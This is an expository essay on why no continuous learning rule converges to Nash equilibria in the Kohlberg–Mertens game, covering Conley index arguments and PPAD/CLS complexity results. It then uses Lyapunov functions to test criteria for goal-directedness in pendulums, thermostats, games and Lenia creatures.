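Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2012), in *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory*, stated that no rule has a chain recurrent set equal to the set of Nash equilibria in every game. They considered rules that leave every Nash equilibrium fixed, including rules that allow several directions of motion from the same state. Their argument takes a few lines and uses one game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. The row player's payoff comes first:

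| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top always earns the row player at least as much as either of the other two strategies. Middle ties with Top only if the column player never plays Left, and Bottom ties with Top only if the column player never plays Right. The game is symmetric, so Left has the same advantages for the column player.

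These conditions leave six pure equilibria: Top–Left, Top–Right, Middle–Right, Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left. Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one player's strategy. The player who switches earns the same before and after, so every mixture of two neighbours is also an equilibrium. There are no other equilibria, so the full set is a closed loop of six edges in the four-dimensional space of mixed profiles.

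Benaïm and colleagues compare the loop's index with its Euler characteristic. The index of a connected group of equilibria is the number of equilibria that remain nearby after a small, typical change in the payoffs, with each counted as +1 or −1. The indices in a game always add up to 1, and this loop is the only group, so its index is 1. The Euler characteristic of a loop is its number of corners minus its number of edges, here 6 − 6 = 0. If the loop were the whole chain recurrent set, it would be an attractor, and for an attractor made of equilibria the index and the Euler characteristic should be equal.

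They cite two papers for that last step, one of them a preprint. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) calls the argument incomplete, partly because the preprint seems never to have appeared, and gives a full proof by a different method. This proof covers every learning rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless.

Their later paper, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), proves a stronger statement. It calls a rule Nash convergent if every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point and some continuous function V meets two conditions:

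1. V falls strictly along the trajectory of every state that is not a Nash equilibrium;
2. V is constant on each connected group of Nash equilibria.

If a learning rule's chain recurrent set were exactly the set of Nash equilibria, Conley's theorem would supply a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases along every trajectory outside the equilibria. But no learning rule is Nash convergent in the Kohlberg–Mertens game.

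### A film across the loop

Suppose the game had such a rule. V is constant on the loop and higher everywhere else, because it can still fall there. For any number λ above the value of V on the loop, the states with V at most λ form a closed region that the rule maps into itself and shrinks onto the loop. This region is the whole state space when λ is large and fits inside a thin tube around the loop when λ is small.

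We can stretch a film across the loop, like soap across a wire frame, because the state space, a product of two triangles, has no hole. Suppose every point of the film then moves according to the rule. The film may fold or bunch up, but it cannot tear, because the rule is continuous, and its edge stays on the loop, because equilibria do not move. After enough time the whole film lies inside the tube. But any film that spans the loop has to cross the hole in the middle of the loop, which the tube does not fill, so the rule cannot exist.

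Milionis and colleagues express this with the Conley index, which describes the shape of the regions around an attractor. The index records the separate pieces and the holes of each dimension (formally, the homology groups) of any closed region that the rule carries into its own interior and shrinks onto the attractor. Every such region gives the same result, because the rule deforms larger regions into smaller ones. In this game, the tube has one piece and one hole, while the whole state space has one piece and no hole, so they cannot both be regions around the same attractor. So if the loop is an attractor, its dual repeller is not empty, and some states never converge to a Nash equilibrium.

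A flow on a disc illustrates the repeller. If nearby trajectories approach a circular orbit inside the disc from both sides, at least one point inside the orbit must never approach it, in the simplest case an unstable fixed point. Milionis and colleagues calculate that the repeller in the Kohlberg–Mertens game would have the same index as a fixed point with two unstable directions. If the rule can also run backwards in time, this index implies that the repeller contains a fixed point. That point cannot be a Nash equilibrium, because all the Nash equilibria lie on the loop.

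A learning rule can still work in a game with a loop of equilibria if the game also has an equilibrium in the right place. Benaïm and colleagues describe two drivers who choose among three roads and each get 1 if they choose different roads and 0 otherwise. The equilibria again form a loop of six edges, but there is also a separate equilibrium at which both drivers choose at random. The loop is an attractor and the separate point is unstable. This is a potential game, in which several learning rules have exactly the Nash equilibria as their chain recurrent set. The loop now has index 0 and the point has index 1, so the numbers agree. But if one driver gets slightly more than the other, with the advantage alternating around the loop, every equilibrium on the loop disappears, while an attractor remains nearby.

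### Trajectories that end at equilibria anyway

Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam each suggested an apparent counterexample to the theorem. It starts with a disc of radius 1, on which the state (x, y) moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². Every point on the rim is fixed, and every other trajectory ends on the rim. The disc is then bent so that its rim becomes the loop of equilibria in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, and all states outside the disc move towards it. Every trajectory in the game then seems to end at a Nash equilibrium.

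Chains can move along the fixed points on the rim, as in Conley's square, so the whole film is chain recurrent. No function can decrease across the film while staying constant on its rim.

A simpler rule, which moves every state straight towards one chosen equilibrium, say Top–Left, has the same weakness. The speed is the total amount the players could gain by switching to their best replies, so play stops at any equilibrium it meets on the way. Suppose the row player mixes Top and Middle equally and the column player mixes Left and Centre equally. The row player could gain ½ by playing only Top, and the column player could gain ½ by playing only Left, so play moves to Top–Left. A chain can return by shifting 1% of probability at a time along three edges of the loop, through Top–Right and Middle–Right to Middle–Centre. After these 300 jumps, one more tiny jump puts play on the straight line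 to Top–Left, and the flow carries it through the starting state.

The players' incentives don't prevent this drift, because whoever moves along the loop is indifferent. On the first edge, the column player's shift from Left to Right lowers the row player's payoff by two points but leaves the column player's own payoff unchanged.

The theorem therefore rules out convergence that withstands arbitrarily small errors, but not convergence along exact trajectories. Under the straight-line rule, the distance to Top–Left strictly decreases at every state that is not a Nash equilibrium, so it satisfies the simplest form of the goal criterion even in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. It fails the theorem's second condition because it is not constant on the loop.

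### Settling for nearly an equilibrium

A profile is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, these approximate equilibria form a thickened loop. The same proof works as long as the loop's hole stays open, even though there are more approximate equilibria to reach than exact ones. Milionis and colleagues found by computer that the hole stays open at least up to ε = 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, which is 0.27 in the units of the table. It closes at some value between 0.09 and 0.12.

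This version also applies to games with slightly different payoffs. Milionis and colleagues let the list of 18 payoffs move by a distance of at most ε/4. Every exact equilibrium of the original game is then an ε/2-approximate equilibrium of the new one, and every ε/2-approximate equilibrium of the new game is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the original. The new game's set of ε/2-approximate equilibria therefore contains the original loop and lies inside the thickened loop, so no film inside that set can span the original loop. It follows that the games for which the theorem holds have positive measure, meaning that a randomly chosen game has some chance of being one of them.

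The proof guarantees only a tiny chance. With ε = 0.09, its ball of altered games fills less than one part in 10³⁰ of all such games with payoffs between 0 and 1, though the true set may be much larger. The result also places a stronger condition on the rule, that every approximate equilibrium be a fixed point, so it doesn't affect a rule that passes through approximate equilibria on its way to an exact one.

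*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Piliouras, 2026) extends the topological argument to games in which each player chooses numbers from a range and the payoffs need not be concave. A first-order equilibrium is a state at which no player can gain, to first order, by a small change. The main example is a zero-sum game on a box with quadratic payoffs, whose first-order equilibria are a loop of six edges and one isolated point. No continuous rule can keep all these equilibria fixed and make them together a stable attractor for every starting state. The isolated point is enough to rule this out here, because the loop and the point would be separate attractors, and a connected box cannot be divided into two open basins. The loop matters more for the general theorem, which excludes any target with a hole, however many pieces the target has.

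### Almost all games have a convergent rule

The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate because the pure strategy Top has two pure best replies, Left and Right. In a non-degenerate two-player game, a mixed strategy that uses k pure strategies never has more than k pure best replies. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and these have a finite, odd number of isolated equilibria.

The straight-line rule works when equilibria are isolated, because small jumps can no longer lead from one equilibrium to another and the squared distance to the chosen equilibrium meets both conditions on V. This is how Milionis and colleagues prove that every non-degenerate game has a Nash convergent rule.

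This rule has two defects as a model of learning. First, it can move players against their own interests. Suppose the chosen equilibrium in Coordination is both players on heads, but one player now plays heads 10% of the time and the other 20%. Both would do better with tails, yet the rule moves both towards heads. The second and more serious defect is that someone has to find the equilibrium before play begins, and every known method can take time exponential in the size of the game.

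The theorem does not apply to random rules. If players keep switching to a strategy profile chosen uniformly at random, they will eventually come as close as they like to a Nash equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that a more refined random rule converges almost surely to approximate equilibria, even if each player's behaviour does not depend on the others' payoffs. Whether the theorem covers rules with memory is less settled. One can add the remembered quantities to the state, but the theorem then needs further assumptions.

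### Four ways to converge and a limit on computation

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, by Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, separates several meanings of convergence:

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Every trajectory converges to a Nash equilibrium |
| B | A holds, and some function falls at every state that is not a Nash equilibrium |
| A⁺, B⁺ | A or B holds, and every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point |
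| C | B⁺ holds, and the function is constant on each connected group of equilibria |

Condition A alone allows Tedrake's circle with a single fixed point. Condition B excludes it because no function can decrease all the way round a circle. The extra requirement in A⁺ and B⁺ is easy to meet, since one can slow any rule down so that it stops exactly at the Nash equilibria. The impossibility theorem applies only to C, and the straight-line rule satisfies B⁺ in every game.

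Topology therefore does not prevent a learning rule from reaching Nash equilibria in most games, or in any game under the weaker definitions. Biggar and colleagues look for a computational obstacle instead. They call a rule locally tractable if its next step from any profile can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game. The replicator dynamic qualifies because it requires only averages of payoffs. Local tractability does not limit the number of steps, so a locally tractable rule may take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium.

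P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PPAD contains the search problems that one can efficiently translate into finding a Nash equilibrium. If P = PPAD, a computer could always find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that P = PPAD, but nobody has disproved it.

If the straight-line rule were locally tractable, P would equal PPAD, because one could compute the direction of motion at a single profile and then search that line for an equilibrium. Ruta Mehta found a simple way to do this search for two-player games. After a standard change that makes the game symmetric, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when it satisfies one quadratic inequality for each strategy. On a line, the only unknown in each inequality is the position along the line, so sorting the roots of the quadratics shows where all the inequalities hold.

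In a second family of rules, the direction of play reveals less about where play is heading. These rules cut the state space into slabs with parallel walls through every second equilibrium. Play in each slab heads for that slab's equilibrium, with a small correction that makes the motion match at the walls. If the game has only one equilibrium, there are no walls and every direction points at it, but if there are several, the correction means that the direction at a random profile almost never points exactly at one of them. One query and one search along a line would therefore show whether the equilibrium is unique, which is NP-hard to decide. A locally tractable rule of this kind would imply that NP = RP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

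### Falling functions that are cheap to compute

These two arguments depend on how the particular rules work. A more general theorem in the same paper covers any locally tractable rule with a Lyapunov function that is also quick to compute. Such a pair cannot exist for all games unless PPAD = CLS.

The theorem also uses PLS, the class of problems that one can solve by repeated improvement. In its standard problem, a fast program maps every number, up to some exponentially large limit, either to itself or to a larger number, and it maps 0 to a larger number. The task is to find a number that the program maps to a larger one, which it in turn maps to itself. A solution always exists, since the numbers cannot rise for ever, but applying the program repeatedly from 0 may take exponentially long to reach one. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that CLS consists of the problems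 in both PPAD and PLS. Researchers generally believe that CLS is smaller than either class.

A learning rule's Lyapunov function can have its sign reversed so that it rises as the rule runs. The function's value at a profile, followed by the profile itself, can then be written as one long number. When a step of the rule gives a new profile, that profile has a higher value and so a larger number. Numbers that do not encode a profile with its correct value are left unchanged. Any solution to the standard problem is then a profile whose successor the rule leaves unchanged, and that successor is a Nash equilibrium. Finding Nash equilibria would therefore belong to PLS, as would every other problem in PPAD, and PPAD would equal CLS.

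The result is consistent with Conley's theorem, whose function need not be quick to compute. The 2026 theorem also assumes that play reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps, with probabilities that can be written in a moderate number of digits, so it does not cover rules that only approach an equilibrium in the limit.

### The conjecture without a Lyapunov function

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the Lyapunov function is unnecessary, so that P = PPAD would follow if every game had a locally tractable rule that converges to Nash equilibria, even in the sense of A. Their main evidence is that economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for such a rule for decades without finding one. This is suggestive, but those researchers mostly looked for rules that people might plausibly follow, whereas the conjecture covers every rule that a computer can evaluate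 quickly.

The obvious way to prove it would be to treat the rule as a black box, query its next step at a series of profiles, and compute an equilibrium from the answers, as in the argument about the straight-line rule. Biggar and colleagues model this as a contest between a prover, who has polynomial time, and an adversary, who has unlimited computing power and claims to have a convergent rule. The adversary wins if the prover fails to find even an approximate equilibrium and some convergent rule fits all the answers.

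If P and PPAD differ, the adversary can always win. The adversary answers each query with an exponentially small step in the direction of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which shifts probability to strategies that do better than average. This dynamic stops only at Nash equilibria but can cycle without reaching one. The prover could have computed the same step alone, so the answers give it no new information, and in some games it finds nothing.

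The adversary must then produce a convergent rule that gives the promised answers at the queried profiles. The rule jumps directly to one fixed equilibrium from everywhere outside tiny balls around those profiles, and changes gradually from the promised answers to that jump inside the balls. Play could fail to converge only by cycling among the balls. The equilibrium would then lie extremely close to a line through two profiles the prover already knew, and a search along that line would have found an approximate equilibrium.

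This rules out proofs that find an equilibrium by querying the rule a polynomial number of times, but it leaves room for weaker conclusions by other methods. The proof that leads to PPAD = CLS, for example, builds the rule's program into a new search problem instead of querying the rule. A proof that P and PPAD differ would make these conditional results unconditional, but it would also show that P is not NP. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that none of them brings the question of P and NP closer to an answer.

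## Whether a Lyapunov function for every flow makes the goal criterion trivial

Conley's function may be impossible to compute in practice, but it exists for every flow on a compact space. The goal criterion requires only that a falling function exist, so the theorem seems to give every such process a goal. The argument has three steps:

1. A process has a goal if some function falls along its trajectories.
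2. Every flow on a compact space has a complete Lyapunov function.
3. Therefore every process that such a flow describes has a goal.

If this is right, the criterion is trivial, because it treats a drying puddle and a homing torpedo alike.

A similar argument applies to utility functions, which measure how much an agent wants each outcome. Any behaviour maximises the utility function that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to every other. Anyone can write this function down without studying the agent. Conley's function is harder to obtain, since it must be continuous and depend only on the present state.

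### What "falls" has to mean

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "falls". If "falls" means only "never rises", step 3 follows without Conley's theorem, because a constant function never rises along any trajectory of any system.

Suppose instead that the function must fall strictly wherever the state is moving. No function can do this on a periodic orbit, so the argument fails, but the criterion becomes too strict. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on when a room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C. If the outside temperature stays at 5 °C and the heater's output is constant, the room repeats the same cycle of cooling and warming forever. No function can keep falling around this cycle, yet keeping a room at a steady temperature is a standard example of a goal. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a project description from a Brussels research centre,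 lists it as one.

The most promising reading lies between these two and requires the function to fall strictly along at least one trajectory. The thermostat meets this requirement. Its state consists of the temperature and whether the heating is on, and outside the range from 19 °C to 21 °C the temperature always moves towards that range. The number of degrees by which the temperature lies outside the range is therefore a complete Lyapunov function, which falls until the state joins the cycle and is zero from then on. (Different histories can merge here, so the process cannot run backwards, but Conley's theorem also covers such systems.)

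On this reading the argument fails as it stands, because a complete Lyapunov function may be constant, as it is for the frictionless pendulum and for Matching Pennies, so its existence does not show that anything moves downhill. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that a process has a goal whenever some of its states are not chain recurrent. This condition excludes fairly little, since for a typical homeomorphism (in the topologist's sense) of a compact manifold of dimension two or more, every region contains states that are not chain recurrent. Every state of Conley's square is chain recurrent, but the square still qualifies as having a goal because its height falls wherever anything moves.

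### More than the law of excluded middle

Norton defends Conley's theorem against the complaint that it adds nothing to the law of excluded middle, by which states either recur in a given way or do not. He replies that the theorem offers "real alternatives of some mathematically quantifiable behavior".

A comparison with exact repetition supports this reply. Every state is either periodic or not, but a state can fail to be periodic without any continuous function falling there. In the earlier example of two points moving around two circles, one √2 times as fast as the other, no state is periodic, yet no continuous function falls along any trajectory, because the flow preserves area. Conley's function, by contrast, falls at every state that is not chain recurrent.

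Norton's reply defends the theorem against the charge that it is empty, but it does not defend the criterion. An empty theorem would imply nothing about goals, and a theorem with content still guarantees a Lyapunov function for puddles, pendulums and torpedoes alike, so having one cannot distinguish the torpedo from the others.

### A very weak brake

One could also require that some states not be chain recurrent. This would exclude the frictionless pendulum but not the damped one, which Bedau treats as a standard example of a system without a goal.

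The criterion also separates systems with goals from those without in an odd place. Suppose the friction is so weak that b/m, its strength divided by the mass of the bob, is one millionth per second. A small swing then loses about 0.36% of its energy in an hour and half of it in eight days. Someone watching for an hour would hardly notice any difference from a pendulum without friction, but by the criterion only the pendulum with friction has a goal. The criterion depends on what happens in unlimited time, whereas people usually ascribe goals after watching briefly.

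On a connected compact space, the added condition is equivalent to having an attractor other than the empty set and the whole space. By Conley's formula, every chain recurrent state lies in A or its dual repeller A*, for every attractor A. These two sets are closed and disjoint, so they can cover a connected space only if one of them is empty and the other is the whole space. If A is neither, some states lie outside both A and A*, and these are not chain recurrent.

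So requiring a Lyapunov function that decreases somewhere adds nothing to requiring that an attractor exist. Anyone who thinks that goals are attractors can say so without a theorem about Lyapunov functions.

### A function made from the answer

Conley's proof constructs the Lyapunov function from the attractors and the entire future of each trajectory, so the function cannot explain why a trajectory approaches an attractor. The function is an average of the greatest relative distances from the attractor that the trajectory will still reach, and it falls because these distances shrink as the trajectory approaches.

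A pendulum's energy explains more than Conley's function does, because we can use it to predict where the pendulum will rest under a new force without solving the equations of motion. Suppose a steady wind pushes the bob sideways with a force equal to half its weight. Adding one term for this force moves the energy's minimum from 0° to about 27°, where the pendulum now comes to rest. We would have to rebuild Conley's function from the new trajectories.

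This makes the criterion much less appealing, though it does not prove that the pendulum lacks a goal, since a process could have a goal that we can discover only by watching where it ends up. A falling function looked like a quantity that the process is minimising, but Conley's function need not correspond to anything that acts on the process. It also need not rank the end states, as the example x′ = x − x³ showed, so it cannot represent a preference between them.

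### Running the process backwards

Reversing a flow swaps each attractor with its dual repeller. Conley's formula is symmetric in the two, so the chain recurrent set stays the same. If g is a complete Lyapunov function for the original flow, −g is one for the reversed flow.

So a flow has a goal by this criterion if and only if its reversal does. In the reversed equation x′ = −x + x³, every state between −1 and 1 moves towards 0, the one point that nearby states moved away from in the original flow. The reversed process therefore aims at 0 by the goal criterion.

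Whether this is a defect depends on the case. In Coordination, the reversed flow describes players who want to differ, and their goals are the mismatched profiles, as they ought to be. The result is stranger for a reversed film of a torpedo, in which the torpedo moves from the ship back to where it came from. Few people would say that this withdrawal has a goal, but the reversed flow still has attractors, because on a compact space the states that leave one place must end up somewhere.

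Requiring that many starting states lead to few end states need not exclude reversed processes. In the cubic example, the original flow takes almost all states to two points, and the reversed flow takes almost all of them to one.

### The edge of the system

A pendulum's bob loses energy to the air molecules it pushes, so whether friction appears depends on whether the description includes those molecules. Suppose we put the pendulum and its air in a sealed, insulated box and describe every molecule by classical mechanics. The total energy stays fixed, and in a simple model the possible states form a compact space whose volume the flow preserves. If that space is connected, every state is chain recurrent, and a continuous function that never rises along the flow never falls either. So under the criterion, the pendulum has a goal when we describe it only by its angle and speed, but not when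 we also describe the air.

Samengo (2017) draws a similar conclusion from entropy in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. Entropy here measures how many states a system might be in. Samengo holds that someone can ascribe a goal to a system exactly when its entropy falls, so that a wide range of starting states leads to a narrow range of final ones. For example, a car has to arrive from many starting points and in varying traffic to show that it drives itself, so one successful trip is not enough.

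Samengo's main example is a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell. A gas fills two chambers, and a demon works a small door between them so that molecules can pass only to the left. With 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, the gas loses 100 bits of uncertainty once all of them are on the left. An observer who ignores the demon can say that the gas "wants" to shrink. But the demon had to record where the molecules came from, and the entropy of the gas and the demon's memory together stays constant.

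Samengo concludes that purposeful agents do not exist in themselves and that observers create them by choosing what to include. The example does not support a conclusion quite that strong, because once an observer has chosen a boundary, whether entropy decreases inside it is not up to the observer. Similarly, an object's speed depends on what it is measured against, but it is not a matter of opinion.

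Samengo also suggests why people choose some boundaries and not others. Ascribing a purpose is an easy way to predict what a system will do, and it is useful when the true source of order is unknown or too hard to track. If the demon works only on weekdays, the theory that the gas wants to shrink predicts badly on weekends, and a better theory would include the demon's schedule. Requiring a purpose to be useful for prediction is stricter than requiring a Lyapunov function. The drawback is that a pendulum might have a purpose for someone who knows nothing about gravity but not for a physicist.

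The choice of boundary matters in games too. No function falls for the two players of Matching Pennies together, although each plainly wants something. Let x and y again be the probabilities of heads for the player who wants to match and the player who wants to differ. The first player's own learning changes that player's payoff at the rate

4x(1 − x)(2y − 1)²

which is never negative. The second player's learning changes the same payoff at the rate −4y(1 − y)(2x − 1)², which is never positive. At (0.8, 0.5) the first player's average payoff is 0 and the opponent's learning lowers it at the rate 0.36. At (0.5, 0.2), a quarter of the way round the loop, it is 0 again, but the player's own learning now raises it at the same rate. With the opponent's strategy held fixed, each player has a falling function, namely minus the payoff. The pair has none because the players undo each other's progress.

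### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each depends on how the researcher models goals and agents. One measure they criticise, published by MacDermott and colleagues in 2024, takes a utility function and scores how well one can predict behaviour by assuming that the behaviour maximises that function.

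Their example is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. This corresponds to a constant Lyapunov function, which every trajectory satisfies equally well. MacDermott and colleagues score such cases as zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score.

In another version of the maze, a black hole replaces the cheese. Whichever way the mouse turns, it ends up in the hole, so random behaviour again looks optimal. A function that measures how far the mouse is from the hole would decrease along every path, so the goal criterion would count falling into the hole as the mouse's goal. A better criterion would depend on whether the mouse would have ended up elsewhere if it had chosen differently. We cannot determine this from a single flow, because it gives each state only one future.

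Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same problem arises with attractors, because one can contain another. In the cubic example, {1} and {−1, 1} are both attractors, and the flow does not determine which of them is the goal of a state that moves to 1.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for this, since two kinds of classifier may miss a pattern that another method would find. Their examples are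 more convincing, but they mainly show that a measure needs a stated goal and a stated set of alternatives. Two researchers who agreed on both could get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions.

### Goals that nothing reaches

Defining a goal as the place where the Lyapunov function stops falling causes a problem for processes that never reach their goals. A machine that follows a light but always overshoots may settle into swinging from side to side, so its attractor is the swinging motion and doesn't include the light. Tugby recalls a similar case from Ehring, in which a bird of prey regularly wounds its prey when it means to kill. An observer who inferred the bird's goal from its attractor would conclude that it aims to wound.

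The usual remedy is to define a goal by what would happen in other circumstances. Tugby takes an example from Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. On this account, the cat's goal is a mouse because it would have caught one if one had come out. A flow seems well suited to such claims, since it gives a future for every starting state. These include states with a mouse, but also states with a bowl of cream, which the cat would pursue just as eagerly. The flow then has one end state with a mouse and another with cream, and the cat's present state leads to neither if the cat gives up and walks away.

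Tugby describes further counterexamples that match well-known ones about dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it was crouching to catch one. For a flow, the outcome again depends on the boundary. The cat ends up with the salmon if the state includes the owner, and with the mouse otherwise.

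Adding "if there are no obstacles" does not solve the problem of such interference. No one can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the analysis reduces to the claim that the outcome will occur unless something prevents it. It is easy to make the same mistake with attractors. Heylighen writes that a system compensates for perturbations as long as it stays within the same basin of attraction. This is true of every attractor, because the basin is by definition the set of states that return to it. Systems do differ in the size of their basins and in the kinds of perturbation that leave them inside, and a marble and a falcon differ greatly in both.

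Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than a summary of what it would do. It would be a power, meaning a property directed at some outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs. This accounts for the case of the unlucky cat, but Tugby grants that most or even all powers might count as goal-directed if the required degree of plasticity and persistence is low. Nancy Cartwright seems happy with that result, and Babcock argued in 2023 that goal-directedness occurs throughout non-living nature. For them, step 3 would be no reason to reject step 1. They would still need some account of degrees to explain why a falcon is so much more goal-directed than a puddle.

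### Far from equilibrium

Heylighen requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, so something has to keep supplying energy or matter to maintain it. A heated room in winter meets this condition, unlike a marble at rest.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the condition rests on intuition. They report that Heylighen justifies it by saying that a ball in a bowl does not show what we would intuitively regard as goal-directedness. They also object that the condition excludes systems in which energy has no clear meaning, however rich their behaviour. Their example is Lenia, a grid of cells whose values between 0 and 1 change according to those of neighbouring cells. Some patterns in Lenia keep their shape as they travel across the grid, and people call them creatures.

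Cool and colleagues made parts of the grid invisible, so nearby cells had to update using only the visible cells. They ran four creatures in ten such environments, for 2,000 steps from each of 360 starting directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the invisible regions, and the fourth usually died when it met one. Nobody had designed the creatures to avoid anything. In a second experiment, they placed a small invisible patch at each point of a creature's body. The creature made large turns only when it took a long time to recover and lost much of its shape while doing so. The patch positions that caused these turns were next to positions where a patch was fatal.

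They explain this with attractors. A creature's attractor includes its shape at every position and in every direction of travel. After a disturbance, the creature regains its shape but may keep a new direction. They infer that the large turns happen near the edge of the attractor's basin, though they did not compute the edge.

Each cell's value lies between 0 and 1, so Lenia's state space is compact, and Conley's theorem applies if the update rule is continuous. The Lyapunov function it provides would not capture most of the interesting behavior. In an open grid fine enough for directions to be effectively continuous, the small jumps allowed in chain recurrence can gradually turn a creature from any direction to any other. All directions then belong to one chain component, so the function has the same value for all of them. It falls as a creature recovers its shape, but its final value is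 the same whether or not the creature has turned. The function also falls as a badly damaged creature dies, because the empty grid is another attractor.

Cool and colleagues suggest that the geometry of attractors and basins might be enough to measure goal-directedness, with the ball in a bowl at the low end of the scale, but they leave this open. For avoidance, they require that the attractor leave something free to vary and that disturbances change whatever is left free. A marble in a ring-shaped gutter meets both requirements. After a slanting push, it rolls back to the bottom of the gutter, but at a different point on the ring, further from whatever pushed it. A hard enough push throws it out. Any measure based on geometry would therefore have to identify something the creatures do that this marble doesn't.

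Distance from equilibrium is also too weak a condition on its own. A candle flame consumes fuel and recovers its shape after a draught. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) group flames and hurricanes with thermostats and cells as systems with stable or recurrent behaviour, but argue that this is not enough for agency. They care about where the standard for success comes from. A user sets the standard for a thermostat, while a cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive. They therefore describe goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards viability (the system's continued existence) and reserve agency for systems that also anticipate.

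Conley's function decreases towards both the living creature and the empty grid, so it cannot single out one attractor as the goal. By viability, the goal is the living creature. But viability fits some goals badly. A torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds, so its goal cannot be its own survival, and one would have to attribute the goal to the people who launched it.

An animal's goals also come and go. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors, which guide behaviour for a time and serve the animal's self-maintenance. They add that something must initiate the behaviour, and that the behaviour must compensate for disturbances and end in a meaningful way. Such goals can disappear from a description of the whole animal. If an animal got hungry, ate and rested in an exactly repeating daily cycle, all its states would belong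 to one chain component, so Conley's function would be constant throughout the day, even while the animal was hunting.

### Goals fixed in advance

Another approach is to state the goal first and then check whether the process reaches it. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this for programs that learn by trial and error to reach a given state. It draws an arrow from each state to the state that the program's preferred action leads to. Each path of arrows ends at a fixed point or in a cycle. The chosen goal is one possible end, and every other end counts as a failure.

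Suppose a program must reach the last of ten cells in a row. It always moves right, except that in cell 4 it moves back to cell 3. If it starts in any of the first four cells, it ends up moving between cells 3 and 4 forever. From the other six it reaches the goal, so the goal's basin is 60% of the states. A Lyapunov function falls on the way to both the trap and the goal, so the trap counts as a failure only because the goal was chosen in advance. Similarly, a thermostat jammed at 35 °C counts as failing only because its dial is set to another temperature. The method treats the goal as a state that the program never leaves, so a program that would reach the goal and then wander off still counts as successful.

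It is hard to say what fixes a system's goal when nobody has chosen it. Tugby points out that appealing to a designer's intentions explains one kind of directedness by another. Some philosophers appeal instead to a representation of the goal inside the system, but Tugby finds it hard to see how simple systems could literally have one. One could also distinguish a sense of "goal" that requires a representation from one that requires only convergence, but the triviality argument would still apply to the second.

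Even when a goal is fixed in advance, the system may not be trying to reach it. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, models a goal as a state that a system enters by chance and never leaves. If there are ten states and the system moves to one at random at each step, it has an 88% chance of reaching the goal within 20 steps. The chance that it has not yet reached the goal falls by a tenth at every step, although no step is aimed at anything. Butterfield concedes that this should not be called control or feedback, and says one could add a rule that compares the present state with the goal and reduces the difference.

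One could also require the Lyapunov function to be quick to compute, so that a system or an observer could use it to tell whether a change brings the goal closer. This requirement is demanding. For learning rules that reach Nash equilibria, Biggar and colleagues showed that no locally tractable rule can have such a function in every game unless PPAD = CLS. But the damped pendulum still meets the requirement, because its energy is easy to compute. The requirement also makes sense only for a family of systems of growing size, because for a single finite system a table could store all the values of any function.

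### The conditions applied to five systems

The table applies the main conditions to both pendulums, the thermostat that switches at 19 °C and 21 °C, and learners who follow the replicator dynamic in Matching Pennies and in Coordination.

| Condition | Pendulum with friction | Pendulum without friction | Thermostat | Matching Pennies | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete Lyapunov function exists | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
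| Some states are not chain recurrent | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Some function falls wherever the state moves | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Some strictly falling function is quick to compute | yes, energy | no | yes, degrees outside the range | no | yes, minus the shared payoff |
| The attractor is far from equilibrium | no | no attractor but the whole space | yes | no attractor but the whole space | undefined |
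| The end state survives lasting changes | no, it shifts | no end state | yes, within limits | no end state | yes, if payoffs change little |
| Something other than the attractors specifies the goal | no | no | yes, the dial | yes, each player's payoffs | yes, the payoffs |
| The process serves its own viability | no | no | no | only if payoffs affect survival | only if payoffs affect survival |

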